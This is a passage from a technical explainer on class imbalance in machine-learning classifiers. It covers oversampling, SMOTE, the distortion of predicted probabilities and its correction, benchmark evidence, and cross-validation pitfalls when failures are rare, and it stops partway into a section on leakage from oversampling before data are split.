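2. Pick one of the 50 failures at random and add a copy of its row to the data. The original stays in the pool, so it can come up again.
3. Repeat the second step until there are 900 copies.
4. Train the classifier on all 1,900 rows.

The 50 failures now fill 950 rows, an increase by a factor of r = 950/50 = 19. This factor is an average, because the draws are random, and one failure may fill 12 rows while another fills 26. For failures to make up a share q of the training data, r must be 19 × q/(1 − q), which is 4.75 when q is one fifth. The data still describe only 50 distinct failures, whatever the factor. The engineer should copy only training rows, because copying before setting the test data aside puts copies of test failures into the training set.

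### Why copying rows amounts to a class weight

Many classifiers, including logistic regression and neural networks, learn by minimising a loss summed over the training rows. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on run i, and nᵢ the number of rows that failure i fills after oversampling. The total is

L = Σ ℓᵢ (over safe runs) + Σ nᵢ ℓᵢ (over failures)

Since nᵢ averages r, the expected total is

E[L] = Σ ℓᵢ (over safe runs) + r · Σ ℓᵢ (over failures)

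The algorithm would minimise the same loss if the engineer kept the original 1,000 rows and gave failures a class weight of 19. The "balanced" setting in common software does this automatically by weighting each class in inverse proportion to its frequency. A class weight has the same expected effect as copying, but it counts every failure equally and does not almost double the size of the training set. If the loss includes a penalty on large coefficients, oversampling can loosen that penalty slightly, because it counts for less against 1,900 rows than against 1,000.

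The equivalence does not hold for algorithms that count rows. A k-nearest-neighbours classifier has no loss to weight, and classifies a new run by a majority vote of the k closest training rows. With k = 5 and the original data, at least three of the five nearest runs must be failures for the new run to be classified as a failure. After oversampling, one failure among the three nearest distinct runs is enough. Its copies all lie at the same distance from the new run, so they fill the remaining places and win the vote by at least three to two. Even a failure that was a fluke will therefore determine the predictions for new runs close to it.

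Decision trees often have a minimum leaf size, which keeps them from basing a rule on a handful of cases. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) trains gradient boosting models (sequences of small trees, each correcting the ones before) with at least 20 rows in every leaf. In the original data, those rows are 20 different runs. After oversampling by a factor of 19, two failures are enough to fill a leaf, and one is enough if it happens to appear in 20 rows. Class weights typically don't change the row count, so a leaf still needs 20 different runs.

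Random forests average many trees, each trained on a bootstrap sample, which has as many rows as the training set and is drawn from it with replacement. With the original 1,000 rows, the chance that a given failure is missing from a tree's sample is (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 37%. The trees therefore learn from different sets of failures, and averaging them smooths out the peculiarities of each set. After oversampling, each failure has 19 copies among 1,900 rows, so the chance falls to (1 − 19/1,900)^1,900, about five in a billion, and practically every tree trains on all 50 failures. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tipping the Balance* that random oversampling may increase overfitting because of this kind of repetition.

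### SMOTE: new rows between old ones

Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues published SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, in 2002 as an alternative to exact copies. By the count of Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, more than 34,000 works now cite it. SMOTE takes a failure xᵢ, picks one of its k nearest neighbours among the other failures (usually k = 5), and places a new row at a random point on the line between them:

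x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ), with λ drawn evenly from 0 to 1

Suppose one power-grid failure had a load of 90% and a fault of 0.20 seconds, and a neighbouring failure had 110% and 0.30 seconds. With λ = 0.25, the new row has a load of 95% and a fault of 0.225 seconds. To balance the running example, SMOTE would create 18 such rows for each failure.

SMOTE creates each new row between two existing failures and labels it a failure without checking. That label is wrong if the new row falls in a pocket of stable conditions between them. A team with a simulator could check the label by simulating the new row.

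The risk is greater when failures have several causes. Lazanas and Kampouropoulos (2026), in *Breaking the Homogeneity Assumption*, argue that methods such as SMOTE wrongly treat failures with different physical causes as one population. They propose training a separate generative model for each type of failure. On 10,000 simulated records of a manufacturing process, about 3.4% of them machine failures, they report better PR-AUC and recall with their own method than with SMOTE, random undersampling (which discards non-failure records) or a single generative model.

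Intharah and colleagues cite derivations showing that SMOTE's synthetic points do not generally follow the distribution of the real rare class. They also cite a proof by Sakho and colleagues that, with the default number of neighbours, SMOTE tends towards copying the original rows as the dataset grows. SMOTE should therefore differ less from random oversampling on larger datasets.

### What happens to the predicted probabilities

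Many classifiers output a number between 0 and 1 that people read as the probability of failure. Oversampling changes what that number means. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a run with inputs x is a failure are

odds(x) = (density of x among failures / density of x among safe runs) × (number of failures / number of safe runs)

Copying failures at random leaves the first ratio unchanged on average and multiplies the second by r. If p is the probability of failure in the original data and s the output of a well-fitted model trained on the oversampled data, then

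s/(1 − s) = r · p/(1 − p)

and solving for p gives the correction

p = s / (s + r(1 − s))

For the running example, with r = 19:

| Model's output s | Probability of failure p in the original data |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.6% |
| 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.80 | 17% |
| 0.90 | 32% |
| 0.95 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 84% |

An operator who takes an output of 0.9 at face value would expect nine in ten such cases to fail, but about three in ten would. Even the corrected figure reflects the mix of runs in the dataset, which depends on the inputs someone chose to simulate.

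The table also shows why oversampling increases recall. Software usually classifies a case as a failure when the output exceeds 0.5. After full balancing, that threshold corresponds to an original probability equal to the prevalence, 5%. With an ideal model, the engineer could flag the same cases without oversampling by lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05.

A decision threshold also implies a trade-off between errors. As van den Goorbergh and colleagues explain, acting on every case with a probability above 0.1 means tolerating up to nine false positives for each true positive. At 0.05, the limit is 19. An engineer who balances the running example and keeps the default threshold has therefore accepted up to 19 false alarms per failure caught, probably without meaning to. If the engineer had simulated twice as many safe runs, the limit would have been 38, even though missing a failure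 would be no worse than before.

### How large the distortion is in practice

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested this with logistic regression in 24 simulated scenarios, each repeated 2,000 times and scored on 100,000 new cases. Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the constant that must be added to a model's predicted log-odds to make them right on average. If oversampling multiplies the odds by r, the intercept should be about −ln r, which is −0.85, −2.2 and −4.6 for rare-class shares of 30%, 10% and 1%. After random oversampling, undersampling or SMOTE, the median intercepts were no higher than −0.7, −2.1 and −4.5, respectively. For models trained on the original data, they were between −0.05 and 0.03.

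The same arithmetic works on much of the real data that Andersen and colleagues collected. They retrained published risk models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with and without balancing the training data, and left the test data unchanged. The table compares −ln r with some of the intercepts they measured.

| Prediction task and model | Rare class | −ln r | Intercept, original data | Intercept, random oversampling |
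|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.08 |
| Elevated ketones, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −0.09 | −1.32 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.71 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.27 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, AutoGluon | 4.0% | −3.18 | 0.20 | −1.36 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −0.91 |

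The first four models shifted almost exactly as the formula predicts, but the last two shifted much less. This is probably because a very flexible model can fit almost every training row individually. Its outputs on those rows are then close to 0 or 1 whatever the weights, so extra copies of the failures barely change them.

Liu's results fit that explanation. Liu trained random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets and measured expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies across ten bins of predictions. Random oversampling raised this error from 0.052 to 0.064, SMOTE to 0.061 and class weights to 0.058. On the most imbalanced dataset, with a class ratio of 70 to 1, random oversampling raised the error only from 0.008 to 0.010. A model whose predicted odds had increased 70-fold would have had a much larger error. Liu's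 forests used trees grown to full depth, for which one would expect the smallest shift.

The distortion often raises the Brier score too. This is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. For the XGBoost model of undiagnosed diabetes, random oversampling raised it from 0.027 to 0.162. Predicting the 4% prevalence for every patient would have scored about 0.038, so the oversampled model's probabilities were worse than a constant, even though it ranked patients as well as the original did (ROC-AUC was 0.83 for both). *Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction*, another clinical paper from 2026, found similar damage from SMOTE, which raised the Brier score of a logistic regression from 0.076 to 0.130 on a dataset with about 11% positive cases.

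### Repairing the probabilities

One remedy is to reverse the distortion, which has a known form. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* proposes a plug-in correction for models trained on artificially balanced data. In its simulations and in data from a stroke trial, uncorrected models had very poor calibration and corrected ones were generally better calibrated. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues instead refitted only the model's intercept on the original training data. This brought the median calibration intercepts back to between −0.07 and 0.03, except for one unstable combination of undersampling and many predictors.

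The formula is less reliable for SMOTE. When Liu applied it to gradient boosting models trained with SMOTE, the calibration error went from 0.090 to 0.096, which was not a significant change, and on one dataset it more than doubled. Liu hypothesizes that this is because SMOTE alters the distribution of inputs within the rare class, whereas the formula assumes that only the class proportions have changed. However, Liu did not try the formula on models trained with random oversampling. The boosting models' predictions may instead have barely shifted, in which case dividing their odds by r would overcorrect whatever the oversampling method. Comparing predictions with outcomes on untouched data before applying any correction would show whether they had shifted.

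Recalibration fits a curve from the model's outputs to the observed outcomes, using held-out data with the original class mix. It makes no assumption about how the distortion arose. In Liu's experiments, it cut the error of the SMOTE models from 0.061 to 0.021, below that of the models trained without resampling. In *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay*, a 2026 study of stroke patients, recalibration only reversed the harm from SMOTE. A logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.180 with SMOTE, 0.123 after recalibration and 0.122 when trained without SMOTE.

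Recalibration also leaves fewer failures for training. Liu set aside 30% of the training data for it, which would leave 35 of the running example's 50 failures. Recalibration may also not work. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, extended the logistic regression simulations to other learning algorithms. According to Intharah and colleagues' summary, models without any correction for imbalance had equal or better calibration than corrected models in every scenario, and recalibration could not always fix the corrected models.

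### Does oversampling help a classifier tell failures from safe runs?

Poor probabilities might be a price worth paying if the classifier became better at separating failures from safe runs. To test that, one needs a score that does not improve merely because the threshold has moved. Recall improves in that case, and so does the G-mean, which Intharah and colleagues found to be the most common score in research on SMOTE-type methods:

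G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false positive rate))

For the running example, it is √(0.8 × 0.9) = 0.85, and for the classifier that always predicts "safe" it is 0.

The G-mean can rise substantially without the classifier getting any better at separating failures from other runs. Suppose the scores in each class follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the two centres are two standard deviations apart. A well-calibrated model trained on the original data, with the default threshold of 0.5, finds about 16 of the 50 failures and raises 6 false alarms. After the training data is balanced, the model finds 42 failures at the same threshold but raises about 151 false alarms. The G-mean rises from 0.56 to 0.84, while precision falls from about 70% to about 20%. ROC-AUC is 0.92 both times because the ranking of the runs has not changed. In this case, as Intharah and colleagues point out, balancing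 the training data moves the classifier to the threshold that maximises the G-mean.

They then measured the effect in a benchmark of their own. They compared 14 ways of handling imbalance on 110 two-class datasets with six learners, from single decision trees to gradient boosting. They used five repetitions of 5-fold cross-validation, with the same folds for every method, and resampled only the training folds. SMOTE ran on 106 of the datasets, which gives 636 pairs of a dataset and a learner. The share of pairs in which SMOTE beat no resampling depended heavily on the score:

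| Score | Pairs in which SMOTE beat no resampling |
|---|---|
| G-mean | 83.5% |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 61.8% |
| ROC-AUC | 49.7% |
| PR-AUC | 34.3% |

SMOTE usually improved the scores that depend on a threshold, with a median gain of 0.056 in G-mean. It raised ROC-AUC about as often as it lowered it, and the median gain was zero. It lowered PR-AUC, which emphasises precision among the highest-scored cases, more often than it raised it, and it made the Brier score worse in 470 of the 636 pairs.

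Intharah and colleagues also used the two strongest learners to compare SMOTE with remedies that need less computation. The next table gives median differences from SMOTE, first for random forests and then for gradient boosting. Positive numbers mean better performance than SMOTE, including for the Brier score, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Method | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC | G-mean | Brier score |
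|---|---|---|---|---|
| No resampling | 0.000 / 0.000 | +0.006* / 0.000 | −0.046* / −0.042* | +0.003* / +0.002* |
| Tuned threshold | 0.000 / 0.000 | +0.006* / 0.000 | +0.039* / +0.040* | +0.003* / +0.002* |
| Class weights | 0.000 / −0.002 | 0.000 / −0.002 | +0.002 / −0.001 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Random oversampling | 0.000 / −0.004* | 0.000 / −0.001 | −0.010* / −0.007 | 0.000 / −0.001 |

Random oversampling and class weights performed similarly to each other and to SMOTE, much as the equivalence suggests. The tuned threshold used the same model as "no resampling", so those two rows differ only in G-mean. The tuned threshold's G-mean was about 0.04 higher than SMOTE's. The comparison somewhat favours the threshold, because Intharah and colleagues chose it to maximise G-mean on the training folds, while SMOTE kept the default of 0.5. But an engineer would also set the threshold for whatever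 trade-off matters, and doing so leaves the probabilities intact.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues had found similar results in a real dataset of 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, about 20% of them malignant. A logistic regression with the default threshold correctly classified 31% of the malignant tumours in the test set and 96% of the benign ones. Resampling the training data, or lowering the threshold to the training set's prevalence of 19.2%, raised the figure for malignant tumours to between 69% and 75% and lowered the figure for benign ones to between 74% and 78%. ROC-AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 in every case. In the ten datasets of Andersen and colleagues, random oversampling changed ROC-AUC by a median of −0.002 and SMOTE by −0.01.

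SMOTE looks worse with tabular foundation models, the newest kind of classifier. These are neural networks trained in advance on millions of synthetic datasets, and they predict the labels of a new table directly from its training rows. Intharah and colleagues ran one, TabPFN-3.5, on 38 tasks with and without SMOTE. SMOTE lowered its ROC-AUC by a median of 0.017 and its PR-AUC by 0.032, and raised its Brier score by 0.012. Without resampling, TabPFN-3.5 ranked cases better than random forests or gradient boosting, whether or not those used SMOTE. Andersen and colleagues tried random oversampling with an unspecified version of TabPFN on their ketone data, and ROC-AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.75 and PR-AUC from 0.51 to 0.44. This agrees with the larger test, though it comes from a single dataset of 1,768 measurements.

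Oversampling can also reduce accuracy on safety data. Siow (2025), in *A Practical Approach to using Supervised Machine Learning Models*, classified 475 aviation occurrences as incidents or serious incidents from 61 yes-or-no features such as "birdstrike" or "engine fire". Siow trained five types of classifier 100 times each on random splits and applied SMOTE only to the training part. With five neighbours, SMOTE lowered the accuracy of random forests from 77.2% to 74.5% and that of k-nearest neighbours from 69.4% to 66.6%. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four cells of the confusion matrix, also fell significantly for both. Logistic regression, support vector machines and XGBoost showed no significant change. The classes were split 60 to 40, so SMOTE had little imbalance to correct, and the results are weak evidence about data with 2% failures. The yes-or-no features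 may also have suited SMOTE poorly, because it creates new points between existing ones, and a point between a report with a bird strike and one without has a fractional value for that feature.

### The case for oversampling

Weak learners at the default threshold identify more rare-class cases after oversampling, a claim Intharah and colleagues rate as supported. Chen and colleagues' logistic regression on grid data is the kind of model that would benefit. Oversampling is also convenient when the software offers neither class weights nor access to the scores. In that case, someone who needs only a yes-or-no label loses little by oversampling.

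The strongest experimental support for oversampling comes from Kovács's 2019 benchmark of 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets with four learners. Intharah and colleagues report that its average results were better with SMOTE than without oversampling for every learner and every score, including ROC-AUC, which rose from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines and from 0.812 to 0.881 for decision trees. Moving the decision threshold cannot raise the ROC-AUC of a fixed set of graded scores. Part of the gain for decision trees may come from their coarse output, since a tree with few leaves gives few distinct scores and its ROC-AUC then behaves somewhat like balanced accuracy. But training on more failure rows can also make a tree split where it would otherwise have stopped, which would be a real improvement.

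The benchmark's four learners were k-nearest neighbours, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a small neural network. It included no strong ensemble of trees, no class weights and no tuned threshold. Elor and Averbuch-Elor, in a 2022 preprint that Intharah and colleagues discuss, compared weak and strong learners and found that balancing helped the weak ones but did not improve prediction for the strong ones. That would reconcile Kovács's averages with the later results.

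*Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) is also partly favourable. It tests 16 resampling methods on 23 datasets, six of them from cybersecurity, using software that picks and tunes the classifier automatically. On most datasets, at least one method improved on the original data, and plain SMOTE brought the largest gains. Leaving the data unchanged still outperformed a large portion of the methods. The improvement on most datasets is weaker evidence for resampling than it sounds, because the benchmark compared 81 resampling configurations with a single baseline, and some of that many will beat it by luck.

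A median difference of zero can also hide real gains on particular datasets. In a further test by Intharah and colleagues with gradient boosting, SMOTE improved PR-AUC by more than 0.01 in 10 of 30 groups of related datasets and lowered it by more than 0.01 in 5. A new dataset might be one that benefits, so SMOTE is worth trying as long as it is compared with the same learner using class weights and with the same learner using a tuned threshold. Researchers who propose new methods rarely make that comparison. Of the 71 experimental studies that Intharah and colleagues examined, one included class weights and three included a moved threshold. Of the 69 that proposed a method, 68 reported that it was the best overall. The study with class weights, by Yadav and Vijay, was also the only one to register its protocol in advance, and its new oversampler did no better than class weights, random oversampling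 or no resampling.

Resampling seems more useful when there are more than two classes. Intharah and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which R. Liu and Luo compared more than 40 methods on 57 datasets and found resampling, including SMOTE, more competitive on multiclass tasks than on two-class ones. Predicting how a run will fail, as well as whether it will, is a multiclass task. A single threshold is not enough for such a task, though class weights still apply. The evidence is still thin, since only 13 of the 37 SMOTE-type methods that Intharah and colleagues survey come from papers that generate data for three or more classes.

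## How does k-fold cross-validation work when there are few failures?

Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with its alternatives by k-fold cross-validation, which lets a small dataset serve for both training and testing. For the running example of 1,000 runs and 50 failures, with k = 10, it works like this:

1. Shuffle the runs and divide them into ten folds of 100.
2. Set one fold aside and train a classifier on the other 900 runs. Every step that learns from data belongs here, including feature scaling and oversampling.
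3. Use the classifier to predict the 100 runs in the fold set aside, and keep the predictions.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with a fresh classifier until each fold has had its turn.
5. Compute the score, either fold by fold and then averaged, or once from all 1,000 predictions.

The engineer usually then trains a final classifier on all 1,000 runs and uses the cross-validated score to estimate how well it will do. The estimate tends to be slightly pessimistic, because the final classifier learns from 50 failures, while each of the ten classifiers trained during cross-validation learned from about 45. A larger k narrows that gap but leaves fewer failures in each fold.

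### What scarcity does to a fold

With five failures in a fold, recall can only be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. If the true recall is 80%, the classifier will, by chance alone, catch all five failures in about a third of the folds and three or fewer in about a quarter. Recall of 100% in one fold and 60% in another is therefore not evidence of any other difference between the folds.

A plain shuffle doesn't guarantee five failures per fold. In the running example, most folds will get between one and nine. If the dataset has only 10 failures, a given fold has about a 35% chance of getting none (0.9¹⁰), and all ten folds get one each in only about 1 shuffle in 2,600. Recall and ROC-AUC are undefined in a fold without failures. Forman and Scholz (2010) point out in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* that some software then stops with an error, while other software silently scores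 the fold as zero or skips it.

Stratified cross-validation prevents most of this. It separately divides the failures and the safe runs among the folds, so that the folds differ by at most one case in each class. In the running example, every fold gets 5 failures and 95 safe runs. With 10 failures, every fold gets one, and recall in each fold is either 0% or 100%. If k is larger than the number of failures, some folds contain no failures.

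Stratification spreads the failures evenly across folds but can't add to them. Douzas and Bacao (2017), in *Oversampling for Imbalanced Learning Based on K-Means and SMOTE*, tested oversampling methods partly on ten simulated datasets with 3,000 or 4,000 rows, of which only 13 to 26 belonged to the rare class. They used 5-fold cross-validation, so even an even split left only two to six rare cases in each test fold. They repeated the procedure five times, which averages out the effect of how the rows happened to be split. But every repetition reuses the same rare cases, as few as 13, so if those cases are unusual, the results of all five repetitions will be too.

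### Averaging over folds or pooling the predictions

For accuracy, it makes no difference whether one averages ten fold scores or scores all 1,000 predictions together, provided the folds are the same size. The same goes for recall if every fold has the same number of failures. It does make a difference for F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

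TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. In the running example they are 40, 95 and 10, so the classifier's F1 is 80/185, or 43%.

Forman and Scholz give a real example from text classification, with 15 positive cases among 1,504 and four stratified folds:

| Fold | Positives | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
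| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 24% | 100% | 38% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 38% | 75% | 50% |
| All | 15 | 14 | 19 | 42% | 93% | 58% |

The last row pools the counts, which gives an F1 score of 28/48, or 58%. For the same predictions, averaging the four F1 scores gives 69%, and averaging precision and recall over the folds before combining them gives 73%. The averages are higher here because the first fold, where the classifier flagged three cases, all correctly, counts as much as the third, where it flagged 17 and got 13 wrong.

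To compare the methods, Forman and Scholz simulated 10-fold cross-validation a million times on 1,000 cases, using a classifier whose true F1 they had fixed in advance. Pooling the counts was almost unbiased. Averaging F1 over folds gave an underestimate on average, although it gave a higher figure than pooling in the example above. It underestimates because missing one more failure by chance lowers a fold's F1 by more than catching one more by chance raises it. The biases grew as positives became rarer and as the classifier became less accurate. *Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis* (2022) also reports a significant negative bias from averaging F1 over folds, on a benchmark of brief facial expressions.

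The problem is worse when the classifier flags nothing in a fold, because precision is then undefined. In another of Forman and Scholz's examples, a classifier found 10 of 16 positives with no false alarms but flagged nothing in one of the four folds. Its pooled F1 was 77%. Averaging F1 across folds gave 67% if that fold counted as zero and 89% if it was left out. Counting such folds as zero also favours classifiers that raise more false alarms, because flagging a few cases in every fold avoids the zeros.

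For ROC-AUC, Forman and Scholz instead recommend computing it in each fold and averaging the results, because pooling compares scores from different classifiers, which may use different scales. On a task with 38 positives, the four folds had ROC-AUCs of 96%, 91%, 94% and 87%, an average of 92%. Pooling the same scores gave 80%. Each classifier ranked the cases in its own fold well, but a score of 0.3 from one classifier did not mean the same as 0.3 from another. Pooling makes sense only if the aim is to penalise that inconsistency.

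Averaging across folds is less reliable when failures are few, because each fold compares few pairs of a failure and a safe run. In the running example, each of ten stratified folds compares only 475 such pairs, so together they cover a tenth of all 47,500. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) reports that averaged estimates vary a lot on small datasets, while pooled ones can be arbitrarily wrong. Leave-pair-out cross-validation avoids both problems by holding out one failure and one safe run at a time and checking which gets the higher score. In the running example, this requires training 47,500 classifiers, one for each pair.

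Software defaults may not match these recommendations. In the version of the WEKA toolkit that Forman and Scholz examined, one interface pooled both F1 and ROC-AUC, and another averaged both.

### Why leave-one-out can score below chance

An engineer with very few failures may want to hold back as little data as possible. Leave-one-out cross-validation sets k equal to the number of runs, so each classifier trains on all runs but one. ROC-AUC can't be calculated from a single run, so the engineer has to pool the predictions from all the folds first.

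Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, show that this builds in an error. Let N be the number of runs, μ the failure share and yⱼ the label of the run left out, 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe run. The failure share of the remaining training data is

μ₋ⱼ = (μN − yⱼ) / (N − 1)

In the running example, the failure share of the training data is 49/999, or 4.905%, when the run left out is a failure, and 50/999, or 5.005%, when it is safe. This share is always lower when the held-out run is a failure, so a classifier that ignores its inputs and predicts the share gives every failure a lower score than every safe run. Its ROC-AUC is 0, where a fair test would give 0.5. A classifier that predicts the negative of the share gets an ROC-AUC of 1.

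Real classifiers are affected more when their predictions stay closer to the training average. Austin and colleagues generated datasets of pure noise, on which no classifier can do better than chance. Under leave-one-out, logistic regression had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.23, while random forests and 5-nearest-neighbours both had 0.48 because their predictions stay less close to the average. Heavy regularisation, which shrinks a model's coefficients, pulls predictions towards the average. In the 2024 preprint of the same paper, they found that heavily regularised logistic regressions scored 0 on noise, while the least regularised scored 0.48. Tuning regularisation by leave-one-out therefore tends to select too little of it.

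Leaving out several runs at a time weakens the effect, and exact stratification removes it because every training set then has the same share of failures. On noise with 20% positives, leaving out one positive and four negatives at a time gave an average of 0.50. With 10% positives, groups of five can't be exactly stratified, since each would need half a positive, and the averages fell below 0.45.

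Austin and colleagues propose removing one more run from the training data, chosen at random from the class opposite to the held-out run. In the running example, every classifier then trains on 49 failures and 949 safe runs. The bias this corrects is largest where the signal is weak. On noise, the rebalanced procedure gave logistic regression scores that did not differ significantly from 0.5. On 49 public datasets, each cut down to 50 cases, it raised the median ROC-AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. The gains were smaller when they re-evaluated published medical models, for example from 0.692 to 0.697 for predicting preterm birth and from 0.817 to 0.833 for predicting complications of a cancer therapy.

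In *Recent paper*, a discussion thread on the forum of the statistics software Stan, one respondent objects that the problem has long been known and that leaving out two cases was the traditional way to balance the classes. The respondent expects less bias in the log score, which judges each predicted probability directly, than in accuracy or ROC-AUC. In the running example, ten stratified folds avoid the problem because each training set contains 45 failures and 855 safe runs, and averaging ROC-AUC over the folds never compares scores from different classifiers.

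### Keeping related runs together

So far each row has been a separate run, but many rows can also be time steps of one simulated trajectory or variants of one scenario. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise first deciding what will be new when the classifier is in use. All rows from the same unit, whether that is a trajectory or a scenario, then have to stay in the same fold.

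Suppose each of the 1,000 runs supplies 20 time steps, and the engineer labels every step with the outcome of its run. The dataset now has 20,000 rows, including 1,000 failure rows from the 50 failed runs. If the engineer shuffles the rows into ten folds, then for each held-out step, an average of 17 of the 19 other steps from the same run are in the training data. A nearest-neighbour classifier can match the held-out step to the one just before or after it and copy that step's label. The classifier will look nearly perfect even if the inputs contain no information about which new runs will fail.

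Grouped cross-validation assigns whole runs to folds, and each run takes its 20 steps with it. With stratification, every fold then has five failed runs and 100 failure rows. Recall may seem to move in steps of one point, but it still depends on five runs. Baygin and colleagues give a formula for how much independent evidence such rows contain:

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)c)

where N is the number of rows, m the number per run and c the correlation between rows from the same run. With c = 0.6, the 1,000 failure rows are worth about 81 independent ones. As c approaches 1, the figure approaches 50, the number of failed runs. Since c is rarely known precisely, Baygin and colleagues consider it safer to count the units themselves.

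How large a group has to be depends on how the classifier will be used. If it will be used on new runs of familiar scenarios, grouping by run is enough. If it will be used on new scenarios, all variants of a scenario belong in the same group. If someone cross-validated on the extra states that Phan and colleagues simulated around each failing state, those would form a group too. Larger groups are harder to stratify, because if one scenario accounts for 20 of the 50 failures, all 20 go in one fold.

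The size of the error depends on how much related rows have in common. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared random and grouped folds on a dataset of advertisement clicks and found that random folds raised ROC-AUC by only 0.01. That is a single dataset, and rows about the same advertisement probably have less in common than neighbouring steps of a simulated trajectory. Comparing the row-level score with the grouped score reveals the problem, but repeating the row-level split does not, because every repetition contains it.

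### How far to trust the error bars

People often report a cross-validated score with a 95% interval, usually calculated as the score ± 1.96 s/√k, where s is the standard deviation of the k fold scores. For the four ROC-AUCs in Forman and Scholz's example, s is 3.9 points and the interval is 92% ± 3.8.

Roth tested this recipe on about 1,800 datasets. For each, Roth ran 5-fold cross-validation on half the rows and checked whether the interval contained the ROC-AUC on the other half. It did about 55% of the time, with little difference between logistic regression, random forests and decision trees.

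Overlapping training sets are a main cause. With five folds, each classifier trains on four of them, and any two classifiers share three. If the failures in the dataset happen to lack some important type, all five classifiers will have the same gap. Their scores may agree closely and still all be off in the same direction. The spread between folds reveals only the part of the error that the folds do not share. If σ² is the variance of a single fold score and ρ the correlation between two of them, then on average

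s² = σ²(1 − ρ)

while the variance of the mean score is

(σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The recipe is right only if ρ = 0. If ρ is positive, the interval is too narrow because s² is too small and the true variance is larger than σ²/k. Roth puts the interval at about 1.7 times too narrow, which for five folds would correspond to a ρ of about 0.27.

Nobody can simply estimate ρ from the fold scores and correct for it. As Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, explain, one round of cross-validation supplies a mean and a variance, but there are three unknowns: the true mean, the true variance and the correlation. Corrections have to assume something. A common one, by Nadeau and Bengio, takes ρ to be the share of data in each test fold. For five folds that is 0.2, which widens the interval by half. Roth compared several options,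 this time repeating the 5-fold procedure three times per dataset:

| 95% interval | Coverage, logistic regression | Coverage, decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| s/√k, multiplied by 1.96 | 61% | 57% |
| s/√k, with a larger multiplier for few folds | 75% | 72% |
| Nadeau and Bengio's correction | 76% | 76% |
| Cross-validation rerun on 500 bootstrap samples | 67% | 22% |
| s without division by √k | 87% | 87% |

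Roth attributes the 22% to the instability of decision trees. Another likely cause is that a bootstrap sample contains repeated rows, so copies of test rows end up in the training folds, where a tree can memorise them.

Roth recommends the last option, which would change the interval in Forman and Scholz's example to 92% ± 7.7. Omitting √k has no theoretical basis, and Roth describes the resulting interval as deliberately too wide. The coverage figures probably make all the intervals look somewhat worse than they are, because Roth checked them against the score on the other half of the data, which has its own sampling error. If the two halves are equally noisy, an interval that contains the true ROC-AUC 95% of the time will contain the score on the other half only about 83% of the time. Coverage of 87% is therefore high enough, but 55% is still too low.

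The same overlap makes tests of whether one classifier beats another unreliable. In 420 scenarios, Zeng and colleagues made two copies of a dataset, scrambled the same share of labels in each, and trained the same algorithm on both, so that neither model had a real advantage. A paired t-test on ten fold scores should give a false positive 5% of the time, but it gave one about 19% of the time. When they repeated the cross-validation 30 times and treated all 300 fold scores as independent, the rate rose to 77%. Of 210 biomedical studies in high-impact journals that tested such differences on cross-validation results, 204 ignored the dependence between fold scores. Their conclusions may still be right, since the scores are valid and a large difference can remain significant under a stricter test.

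Zeng and colleagues propose randomly splitting the data in half, cross-validating within each half, and repeating this with new splits. The two halves of a split share no cases, which makes it possible to estimate both the variance and the correlation. In their simulations, the method kept false positives near 5% and detected real differences at least as well as the other valid tests. But in the running example each half would contain only 25 failures, and with ten folds each classifier would train on 22 or 23 of them. For small datasets, Zeng and colleagues consider a t-test with Nadeau and Bengio's correction a reasonable alternative, although it produced too many false positives in some of their simulations with ten folds.

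## What goes wrong when data are oversampled before they are split?

Cross-validation tests a classifier on rows that it did not see in training. Oversampling before dividing the data into folds can break that condition, because it duplicates rows, and a copy of a test row may end up in the training data. This is a form of leakage, in which information from the evaluation data reaches a model during training or selection. Oversampling only the training data after the division avoids this problem.

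Oversampling looks like routine data preparation, so it is easy to do before splitting the data. Papers often leave the order unclear. Of the 71 experimental studies that Intharah and colleagues examined, 34 state that they resampled only the training data and 36 do not specify whether they did.

### The two orders

Take the running example of 950 safe runs and 50 failures, this time with five folds. In the wrong order, the engineer oversamples first:

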